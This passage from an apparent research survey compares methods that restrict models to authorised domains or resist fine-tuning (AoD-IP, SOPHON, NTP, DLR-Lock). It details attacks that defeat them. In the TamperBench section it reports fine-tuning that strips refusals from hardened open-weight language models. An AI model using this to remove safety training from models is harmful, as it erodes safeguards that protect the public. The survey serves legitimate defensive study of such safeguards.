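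The DSO rerun failed to reproduce the original result, even though it used the same four test sets and its ordinary model was almost exactly as accurate. Its protected model kept 37.3% accuracy instead of 14.8%. The per-domain results in the *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* give a fall of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 15.5 in the main paper. The difference is clearest on USPS, where both papers start from an ordinary accuracy of about 86%. Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced it to 13.8%, while the rerun reduced it only to 71%.

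With MNIST-M as the source, the rerun lowered accuracy on USPS from 83% to 13%, close to the original 7.8%. On MNIST, accuracy fell only to 53%, compared with 14.7% in the original. This difference suggests that the generated images covered some kinds of change in the rerun and missed others.

In the appendix, Wang, Chi and colleagues write that they reran the original code with its original settings, except that they removed a patch that the source-only training data carries by default. If the original models had learned to expect a patch, they would fail on any picture without one, which could explain the low scores. But Wang, Xu and colleagues describe patches only for their tests of ownership and authorisation, which they report in separate tables, so this explanation works only if the released code differs from the paper's description. The two sets of experiments also used different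 training data, which may have mattered.

DSO's reported advantage over the generative method depends on which of the generative method's results is right. In the appendix, DSO left an average of 32.3% accuracy on the same four test sets, where lower is better. That is better than the 37.3% from the rerun of the generative method but far worse than the original 14.8%. H-NTL's designers also got low restricted accuracy when they reran the generative method on two other pairs of digit sets, so most of the evidence favours its stronger result, at least on digits.

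### Vision-language models

CLIP, the model from the earlier unlearning experiments, picks the class whose text vector is closest to the picture's vector. It is harder to restrict than a VGG network because it already works on many styles of picture. After ordinary training on one Office-Home domain, CLIP averaged 82.7% accuracy on the others, compared with 36.9% for the benchmark's VGG-13.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorize-on-Demand*, propose AoD-IP as a successor to IP-CLIP (2025), the prompt module for frozen models. They object that earlier methods fix the authorised domain during training, so the owner has to retrain the model whenever a customer needs another one. AoD-IP lets the user switch domains later with a credential from the owner.

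The design adds three small trainable networks to a frozen CLIP:

1. Two of them turn a picture's features into an image token and a domain token, which are vectors that CLIP's text encoder can read.
2. The third, called the encryption projector, turns features of the authorised domain into a credential token.
3. The text encoder reads the three tokens together. The model compares the result with the picture's features and scores each class, plus one extra class that means "unauthorised".

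Training teaches the model to give authorised pictures their true class when they come with the credential. With the same credential, the model learns to answer "unauthorised" for restricted pictures and for authorised pictures whose style has been randomly edited. The edited pictures stand in for domains the owner has never seen. A further loss term pushes the text features for authorised and edited pictures apart. This is in effect the extra-class method from the H-NTL comparison with a credential added, so it too needs no class labels for restricted pictures.

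The owner keeps the encryption projector after release, so a user who needs a new domain can request a credential for it from the owner. In one test, Amazon pictures were the authorised domain and DSLR pictures were the restricted one. After training, a Webcam credential gave 97.5% accuracy on Webcam pictures, while accuracy on DSLR pictures stayed at 0%.

Switching worked less well on harder data. One model had Office-Home's product pictures as its authorised domain and the dataset's everyday photographs as its restricted one. After a switch, it scored 85.3% on art but also got 19.5% of the everyday photographs right.

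### Results on CLIP

*Authorize-on-Demand* also adapts the older methods to CLIP and compares all of them. Each cell gives the average drop in source accuracy, then in restricted accuracy, in percentage points. Mini-DomainNet has 126 classes.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 2.1 / 65.0 | 0.6 / 39.8 | 1.0 / 50.5 |
| CUTI-domain | 1.3 / 82.9 | 1.4 / 61.2 | 2.2 / 63.3 |
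| CUPI-Domain | 0.9 / 83.5 | 0.8 / 63.1 | 1.4 / 64.9 |
| H-NTL | 3.4 / 83.5 | 19.4 / 69.3 | 16.7 / 74.4 |
| SOPHON | 2.3 / 85.0 | 6.6 / 46.8 | 8.8 / 48.5 |
| IP-CLIP | 0.0 / 83.1 | 0.2 / 65.0 | 0.3 / 65.5 |
| AoD-IP | 0.0 / 88.3 | 0.1 / 74.6 | 0.3 / 69.8 |

AoD-IP has the best balance between low accuracy on restricted domains and high accuracy on the source domain on all three datasets. Its restricted accuracy was about 0.3% on Office-31, 8% on Office-Home and 13% on Mini-DomainNet, with almost no loss on the source domain. On Mini-DomainNet, H-NTL lowered restricted accuracy further but lost 16.7 points of source accuracy.

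The ranking warrants some caution because the same research group designed CUTI-domain, CUPI-Domain, IP-CLIP and AoD-IP and also adapted the competing methods to CLIP. The group had more reason to tune its own methods well than to tune the competing ones.

These runs also suggest that the collapses in NTLBench come from a hard source task, not from the number of classes as such. CUPI-Domain lost 54.7 points of source accuracy on Office-Home with VGG-13 but only 0.8 with CLIP, although the number of classes was the same. CLIP can recognise most of these objects before training, so the source loss starts low and the restricted loss is unlikely to overwhelm it. However, H-NTL lost more source accuracy on Office-Home with CLIP than with VGG-13.

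The domain-unlearning results for CLIP given earlier are hard to set beside these, partly because Kawamura and colleagues trained on so few pictures.

### The extra class and the frozen model

AoD-IP's low scores count every answer of "unauthorised" as a mistake, which is reasonable if users see only the final answer. But a user who sees the scores for all classes could ignore the "unauthorised" class and pick the highest of the rest. The training loss raises that class above the others but does not reward changing their order, so the runner-up may often be the correct class. *Authorize-on-Demand* doesn't report accuracy with the extra class removed, which would show how much of the model's ability remains.

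The frozen encoders are a larger weakness, because CLIP's weights are public and AoD-IP leaves them unchanged. Anyone who holds the files could discard the three added networks and write ordinary text prompts such as "a photo of a chair". IP-CLIP has the same problem, but MAP avoids it because the owner releases only the pruned network. For models built on a frozen base, the restriction seems to hold only while the owner runs the model and users send it pictures.

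Wang, Wang and colleagues set aside credential theft, reverse engineering and replay attacks as separate concerns. On Mini-DomainNet, the check on inputs recognised only 82% to 89% of restricted pictures as unauthorised, depending on the pair of domains, and let the rest through.

They also tested AoD-IP with a patch on the authorised pictures and with unknown restricted domains. Averaged over each dataset, accuracy was 77% to 86% on patched authorised pictures and 4% to 7% on everything else. The patched version was much less accurate on some domains, scoring 56.5% on Office-Home's clip art against 74.9% for the version without a patch.

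### When the original loss does nothing

The supplement to *Authorize-on-Demand* (2026) gives results for each pair of domains. With Webcam as the source and DSLR as the restricted domain, the original method barely lowered accuracy on DSLR pictures. An ordinary CLIP model scored 92.5% on them, and after training with the original loss it still scored 91.3%.

Two other results suggest that a method can separate the two domains, even though both show the same kinds of office object through different cameras. With the roles reversed, the same loss cut accuracy on Webcam pictures from 98.8% to 8.8%. CUTI-domain, which has no MMD term, cut accuracy on the failing pair to 2.5%.

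Office-Home shows the same all-or-nothing pattern. The original loss lowered restricted accuracy by less than four points on four of the 12 domain pairs, and by 38 to 76 points on the other eight. One of the four has art as the source and everyday photographs as the restricted domain. Accuracy on the photographs was 88.5% both before and after, although the two domains don't look alike to a person.

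The product in the original loss could explain this, because it gives wrong answers on restricted pictures little weight until the features separate. If MMD starts near zero, training reduces to ordinary training on the source domain. CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions, so it probably gives a painted chair and a photographed chair similar features, and the distance between art and photographs may start small. Small differences in the data could then determine whether the features separate enough for the second part of the loss to affect training, so a pair could fail in one direction and work in the other.

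Adding the two parts, as Zeng and Lu do with their separation losses, would remove this dependence, but nobody has tested that change on the failing pairs. An owner who uses the original loss on a pretrained model should check accuracy on each restricted domain separately, because a good average can include a domain where the training had no effect.

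## Does the failure survive further training?

The accuracies reported so far were measured on models as their owners released them. Someone who has the weights can train a model further, which usually restores much of the blocked ability. In NTLBench, each of the five methods lost most of its protection to at least one attack that used a tenth of the training data. Some research groups have designed models to resist fine-tuning. Their own tests show strong resistance, but independent tests of SOPHON and of hardened language models found much less.

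### What the attacker has

How much an attacker can recover depends on the data they have. Hong and colleagues test attackers with three kinds of data: some source data, which every legitimate user has; unlabelled restricted data, such as the pictures the attacker wants to classify; and labelled restricted data.

An attacker who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers cannot retrain it, but might still recover some correct answers by reversing a fixed shift of labels or by editing restricted pictures to look like source pictures. The survey lists attacks with this kind of access as an open question.

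The attacks used CIFAR10 and STL10, each serving once as the source domain. Each attacker had 10% of the training set and trained a VGG-13 network for up to 50 epochs. The benchmark includes several attacks for most kinds of access, and the table shows the one that recovered the most accuracy on the restricted domain. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the source domain, then on the restricted domain. An ordinary model scored 65.7% on the restricted domain without further training.

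| Attacker's data | Original method | CUTI-domain | CUPI-Domain | H-NTL | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 69.5 / 24.8 |
| Source data, plain fine-tuning | 84.2 / 10.0 | 85.3 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 11.4 | 87.8 / 16.2 | 82.2 / 38.1 |
| Source data, TransNTL | 81.7 / 44.3 | 81.3 / 61.0 | 83.1 / 60.6 | 86.3 / 63.7 | 83.8 / 60.1 |
| Unlabelled restricted data | 71.5 / 52.8 | 76.1 / 63.8 | 82.4 / 43.6 | 85.0 / 42.1 | 64.8 / 56.7 |
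| Labelled restricted data | 23.9 / 37.8 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 68.0 / 72.9 |

### Attacks with source data alone

Plain fine-tuning on source data recovered almost none of the lost performance for four of the five methods. In the 2022 tests of the ownership patch, fine-tuning on 30% of the source data also left the failure in place.

TransNTL, an attack designed for these models, also uses only source data, but it raised restricted accuracy to between 44% and 64%. On H-NTL, the result was within two points of an ordinary model. Source accuracy fell by at most 3.8 points, so the attacked model worked on both domains. The 2022 claim of resistance holds for the attacks tested in that paper, but not for attacks with source data in general. This is a serious weakness for an owner who wants to limit paying customers to authorised data, because those customers have the data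 the attack needs.

Hong and colleagues trace the weakness to the poor performance of the original method and CUTI-domain on slightly altered source images, a side effect described earlier. Repairing that damage also restores accuracy on the restricted domain. This makes sense if the model had learned to reject anything not quite like its source data, since it would then reject altered source images and restricted images for much the same reason.

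They also propose a defence, an extra training term that makes the model treat altered source images like clean ones. The benchmark doesn't include models trained this way. The defence may weaken the original restriction. If CIFAR10 and STL10 differ mainly in sharpness, training the model to treat sharpened CIFAR10 images like clean ones could make it fail less on STL10.

### Attacks with restricted data

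The original paper predicted that domain adaptation without source data would not work on models trained with its method. In the benchmark, one such technique raised restricted-domain accuracy for models trained with that method from 9.9% to 52.8%, using only unlabelled images.

The prediction was right about most of the other techniques. Of the six in the benchmark, four left the original method's model below 20% on the restricted domain, and two of those four also reduced its source accuracy to about 9%. Against CUPI-Domain, only one of the six did better than 13%. An attacker without labels can't measure accuracy and so may not know which attempt worked, but a few dozen labelled images would be enough to tell 50% from 10%.

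Fine-tuning a CUTI-domain model on labelled restricted images reached only 15.9%, while the best technique without labels reached 63.8%. An attacker with labels can always ignore them, so the lower figure reflects a poor training run and is weak evidence of how well the model resists. The same applies to the original method.

In several cases source accuracy fell sharply during these attacks, for example from 83.9% to 23.9%. That would matter to someone who wants one model for both domains, but not to someone who only wants to use it on the restricted domain.

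SOPHON's 72.9% is higher than the ordinary model's 65.7%, but the comparison is unfair because the ordinary model had no restricted training data. The survey doesn't report what an ordinary model reaches after the same fine-tuning, or what a new network reaches when trained from scratch on the same images. Without those figures, it is hard to say how much the attacker gained from the released weights.

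Deng and colleagues ran both comparisons on CAFormer, an image network with 54 million parameters, which they pretrained on ten ImageNet classes and restricted on CIFAR-10. When the attacker fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, the model restricted with the original method reached 84.4% to 86.7% accuracy. An unprotected model reached about 85%, and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. In this test, the original method offered no protection against an attacker with plenty of labelled data.

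### Can a new head find the class?

A protected model's features may still indicate which class a restricted image belongs to, and a new classifier head could then use that information.

The evidence is mixed. In NTLBench, new heads trained on labelled restricted images scored between 9.6% and 12.1% using features from the original method, CUTI-domain, CUPI-Domain and H-NTL. These scores are close to chance, as if the features held nothing useful. In the CAFormer test, however, a new head on the original method's features scored 56.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.5% on an ordinary model's features.

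*Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy recovered by further training depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The experiment trained new heads on models that work on MNIST and fail on USPS, using 10% of the USPS data and three learning rates. Accuracy on USPS was 79%, 69% and 26% for the original method, and 18%, 73% and 7% for CUTI-domain. A chance-level score from one setting is therefore weak evidence that the class information is gone.

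EncoderLock, from *Probe-Me-Not* (2024), targets this kind of attack. It changes some of the weights of a pretrained feature extractor so that new heads do badly on restricted data. On digits, it cut new heads' accuracy on restricted sets by up to 78.7% with VGG-11, and by 71.7% to 86.0% with ResNet-18. With VGG-11, accuracy on the source domain fell by at most 3.5%. The protection was weakest for SYN-D and SVHN, which look alike.

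### SOPHON: simulating the attacker during training

Unlike the methods above, SOPHON trains against fine-tuning itself. It aims to make fine-tuning take as much work as training from scratch. The owner starts from a trained model and needs source data and samples from the restricted domain. Training alternates between two loops.

The fine-tuning suppression loop imitates an attack:

1. It copies the current model and trains the copy on restricted data for 50 steps, as an attacker would.
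2. After each step, it measures how well the copy does on other restricted data.
3. It adds up the 50 results and updates the original model so that the copy would have done worse.

The simulated attacks vary in learning rate, batch size and whether the attacker replaces the head. An exact update would need second derivatives, because the copy depends on the original model through all 50 steps. SOPHON uses a first-order approximation that takes less computation, though Deng and colleagues acknowledge it may be less accurate. The normal training reinforcement loop then takes an ordinary training step on source data. By default, SOPHON alternates the two loops 800 times.

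### Losses that settle

The suppression loop needs a measure of failure that doesn't grow without limit, for the reasons given at the start. SOPHON has two for classifiers. The inverse cross-entropy loss is

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is 2.3 when p is 0.9, 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. Its gradient at the correct class's output has size p, so the steps shrink as the model gets worse and training settles. Deng and colleagues show several runs in which training with the ordinary loss reversed diverged or produced invalid numbers, and report no instability in over 200 runs with the new losses.

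The uniform-output loss trains the model to give every class the same probability. The loss's gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so the gradient is zero once the probabilities are equal.

The two losses suit different aims. If the restricted data are photographs of faces labelled by race, the inverse cross-entropy loss targets only predictions of race, and the model could still learn other tasks on faces. The uniform-output loss does not use the labels, so Deng and colleagues expect it to suppress every classification task on those photographs. The method still needs labels in practice, because the simulated attacker trains on them.

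For image generators, SOPHON uses a third loss, called "denial of service". A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from a picture by predicting that noise. The loss is the average of the squared outputs on restricted pictures, which trains the model to predict no noise and so leave the picture unchanged. Since the noise has a variance of 1, always predicting zero should give an average squared error of about 1. The protected model's error on restricted faces was 0.990.

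### SOPHON's results and where they break

The table shows the CAFormer experiment. The last three columns give percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, for three ways of training.

| Starting model | Source accuracy | Whole network | New head only | New head and whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| Original method | 90.2 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
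| SOPHON | 96.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

SOPHON was the only protected model that stayed near chance, far below the 62.7% accuracy of a network trained from scratch. Results were similar across five restricted datasets, where its fine-tuned accuracy was between 8.8% and 19.6%, and across five network designs, where it was at most 18.0%.

The image generator's protection also survived fine-tuning. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, the generator's error was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. The protection slightly raised the generator's error on its own domain, from 0.478 to 0.500.

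These tests all used the same optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With three other common optimisers, restricted accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs, so Deng and colleagues trained for 30 more. The averages reached 49.8%, 75.6% and 78.8%. The two higher averages are 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, so the released weights helped the attacker in those cases. Deng and colleagues point out that the attacker spent about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch needs.

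The 75.6% result came from training with Adam, the optimiser that SOPHON's simulated attacker uses, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't be the whole explanation. The simulated attack lasts 50 steps, while 50 epochs is about 12,500 steps at the rate Deng and colleagues give. The model seems to have learned to resist the beginning of an attack, and longer training was enough to overcome that resistance.

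The defence also takes a lot of computation. With the default settings, three GPUs each simulate a 50-step attack in each of the 800 rounds, for a total of 120,000 simulated training steps, nearly ten times as many as the attack that eventually succeeded took.

SOPHON did much worse in NTLBench. Fine-tuning on labelled restricted data brought its restricted accuracy to 72.9%, the highest of any method. The 50-epoch limit on protective training is probably part of the cause. Fine-tuning the SOPHON model on a tenth of the source data raised its source accuracy from 69.5% to 83.4%, which suggests that it hadn't finished learning the source task. The pair of domains was also harder, since CIFAR10 and STL10 share nine classes and look alike.

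### Non-transferable pruning

Ding and colleagues argue that changing the weights' values isn't enough and that the owner should also remove weights, so that the network has less capacity to learn the restricted domain. Their method, non-transferable pruning (NTP), minimises the source loss, the capped negative restricted loss from the original method, and a new term for the features of restricted data.

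The new term is a ratio. The numerator adds up how far each class's average feature vector lies from the average of all classes. The denominator adds up how far each sample lies from its own class's average. Suppose the features are single numbers, class A has samples at 0 and 1, and class B has samples at 4 and 5. The class averages are 0.5 and 4.5, so the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If training moves class A's samples to 0 and 5 and class B's to 1 and 4, both averages are 2.5 and the ratio is 0.

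Classes can have equal averages and still be distinguishable, though. In the example, a head that answers "B" for any value between 0.5 and 4.5 would be right every time. Ding and colleagues prove that some network both minimises the ratio and makes two classes indistinguishable, but this leaves open whether training finds that network or one like the example.

To remove weights, NTP keeps a second, sparse copy of them. It trains the real weights on the three terms while pulling them towards the copy, then updates the copy by shrinking every value towards zero and setting the smallest to exactly zero. It also keeps a running record of the difference between the weights and the copy, which strengthens the pull wherever they keep differing. The cycle stops when enough weights are zero, by default up to 99% of them.

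### Measuring resistance over many sample sizes

An attacker with 10,000 labelled images may recover more accuracy than one with 100, so measuring accuracy after fine-tuning at only one sample size can mislead. Ding and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on samples of many sizes and plot accuracy against the logarithm of the sample size. They plot a second curve for a network trained from scratch on the same samples. Their measure, the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC), is the area between the two curves.

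In this invented example, accuracies are fractions and the logarithm is to base 10, so each tenfold increase in data has width 1.

| Starting point | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | SLC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | |
| Ordinary pretrained model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Protected model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | −0.175 |

The ordinary model leads by 0.30, 0.20 and 0. The average lead is 0.25 over the first tenfold step and 0.10 over the second, which adds up to 0.35. The protected model trails by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives −0.175. A negative value means that, on the whole, the attacker would do better starting from random weights than from the released ones.

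The average can hide an exception. A protected model that is 0.10 ahead at 100 images and 0.10 behind at the two larger sizes has a negative average, but it still helps an attacker who has only 100 images. Attackers with so little data have the most to gain from someone else's model.

Ding and colleagues report an average SLC-AUC of −0.54 for NTP. Across 20 digit pairs with VGG-11, NTP averages −0.40, compared with 1.04 for the original method and 1.27 for CUTI-domain. Both older methods had positive values on every pair, which means their released weights helped the attacker each time.

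NTP still had positive values on four of the 20 pairs. The largest were about 0.5, for SVHN and SYN-D in both directions. These are two sets of coloured digits, and Ding and colleagues suggest that it's difficult to keep knowledge of one from helping with the other.

The results were weaker on photographs. After NTP, a network trained on ten easier ImageNet classes reached 43.7% on ten dog breeds, compared with 64.8% for an ordinary network, and its source accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.7%. With the two sets swapped, the network still reached 68.7% on the easier classes, and its accuracy on the dog breeds fell by 6.2 points. Ding and colleagues note that NTP is sensitive to its settings, especially the cap on the restricted loss and the share of weights it removes. NTP's designers ran all of these tests themselves, and NTLBench doesn't cover the method.

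### Choosing a network that transfers badly

*ArchLock* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2024) searches for a network design that suits the source task and suits other tasks poorly, rather than changing the weights. To avoid training thousands of networks, it uses a small model to predict which of two designs will do better on a given task. The reported reductions in transferability, up to 30% and 50% on two collections of designs, refer to the design's rank among all the others. Accuracy falls much less. With CIFAR-100 as the source task and a known target task, the chosen design's average rank on other tasks fell from the 99.9th percentile to the 68.7th, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.2% to 89.1%. The largest fall in accuracy in that collection was about nine points, on a set of downsized ImageNet images. These accuracies come from published tables of designs trained separately on each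 task, so they don't show what happens when someone fine-tunes the released weights.

### Language models under independent tests

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to refuse harmful requests and then publish its weights. The refusals correspond to the failure on the restricted domain, and an attacker tries to remove them through further training.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. The study ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the most damaging settings. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

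The worst attack raised every model's score above 0.74, including the hardened ones. TAR, the most effective hardening method, simulates tampering during training much as SOPHON does, and it lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and no defence resisted every attack. Two cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 0.10, but tampering still produced harmful answers.

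Some defences did help against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defence in this comparison, tuned or not, left a score of at least 0.82. SOPHON likewise resisted short attacks but failed under long ones.

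Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and co-workers, who found that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* covers only defences that make a model refuse, so it does not cover models that never learned the restricted knowledge, as in the *DETER* experiments described at the start.

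*Patronus* argues that earlier methods for resisting fine-tuning don't carry over easily to text-to-image models, which have several components and broad knowledge from pretraining. SOPHON's generator was far simpler, since it was trained only on the small images in CIFAR-100.

### Hiding which weights the owner trained

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, build resistance to fine-tuning into a language model's pretraining. Early on, their method picks the 70% of parameters with the largest gradients, then trains only those and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The owner publishes all the weights but keeps the list of trained ones secret. Someone who fine-tunes without the list also changes the untrained weights, which is supposed to disrupt what the model has learned.

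Fine-tuning was less effective on the protected model but still improved its scores. The model, which had about 1.1 billion parameters, scored 50.8% on a sentiment test before fine-tuning and 76.0% after, compared with 83.1% for an ordinary model after the same training. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, the protected model improved from 50.7% to 63.8%, while the ordinary one reached 79.4%.

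The theoretical argument is weak. Wang, Li and colleagues state that a small fine-tuning step on all the weights must raise the loss on the original training data. But the untrained weights were never at their best values, so changing them could lower that loss, and for small steps this effect is larger than the one the proof relies on. The result also doesn't cover the loss on the new task, which is what an attacker cares about.

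### Making training more expensive for everyone

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, explain why it is difficult to train a model to resist training. The defender has to use gradient descent to find weights from which gradient descent makes little progress, and an attacker can use the same gradients. They tried to change the weights of a small network trained on MNIST so that the network computed the same function but its weights were either far from their starting point or in a sharply curved region of the loss, where training tends to be unstable. Scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor produces such weights, but no training run reached them across 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. Distance and curvature are only stand-ins for resistance to fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't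 prove that methods like SOPHON must fail.

Simple tricks such as the scaling don't work either, because an attacker who inspects the weights can undo them. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a standard assumption in cryptography. They define a locking factor as the fewest GPU hours an attacker needs to succeed on the protected model, divided by the fewest needed on the original. The hours include any search for good training settings.

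The DLR-Lock defence exploits the difference in memory use between running a network and training it. When a network is only producing answers, it can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but ordinary training has to keep them all to compute gradients. DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks of a language model with very deep stacks of thin layers that compute nearly the same function with about the same number of parameters.

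For example, a block that works on vectors of 1,024 numbers might have 9.4 million parameters. A thin layer that compresses the vector to 32 numbers and expands it back has about 66,600 parameters, so 141 of these layers have about as many parameters as the block. Training them requires storing at least 1,024 numbers per layer for each word fragment, or about 144,000 in total, while the original block needs roughly 10,000.

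Sakamoto and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who uses plain fine-tuning and stores everything, the locking factor grows at least in proportion to the ratio of the two widths (1,024 to 32 in this example), provided the stored values dominate memory use. For cleverer attackers they rely on experiments with several attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. None of these attacks brought the resources needed for fine-tuning back down to a low level, but the defence's designers ran the tests themselves.

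DLR-Lock doesn't distinguish between domains. It doesn't make the released model fail on any of them, and it makes harmless fine-tuning take more computing resources too. An attacker with enough computing power can also get around the lock by training a new model to copy the locked model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues note that one person could pay to recover an unlocked version and share it with everyone else.
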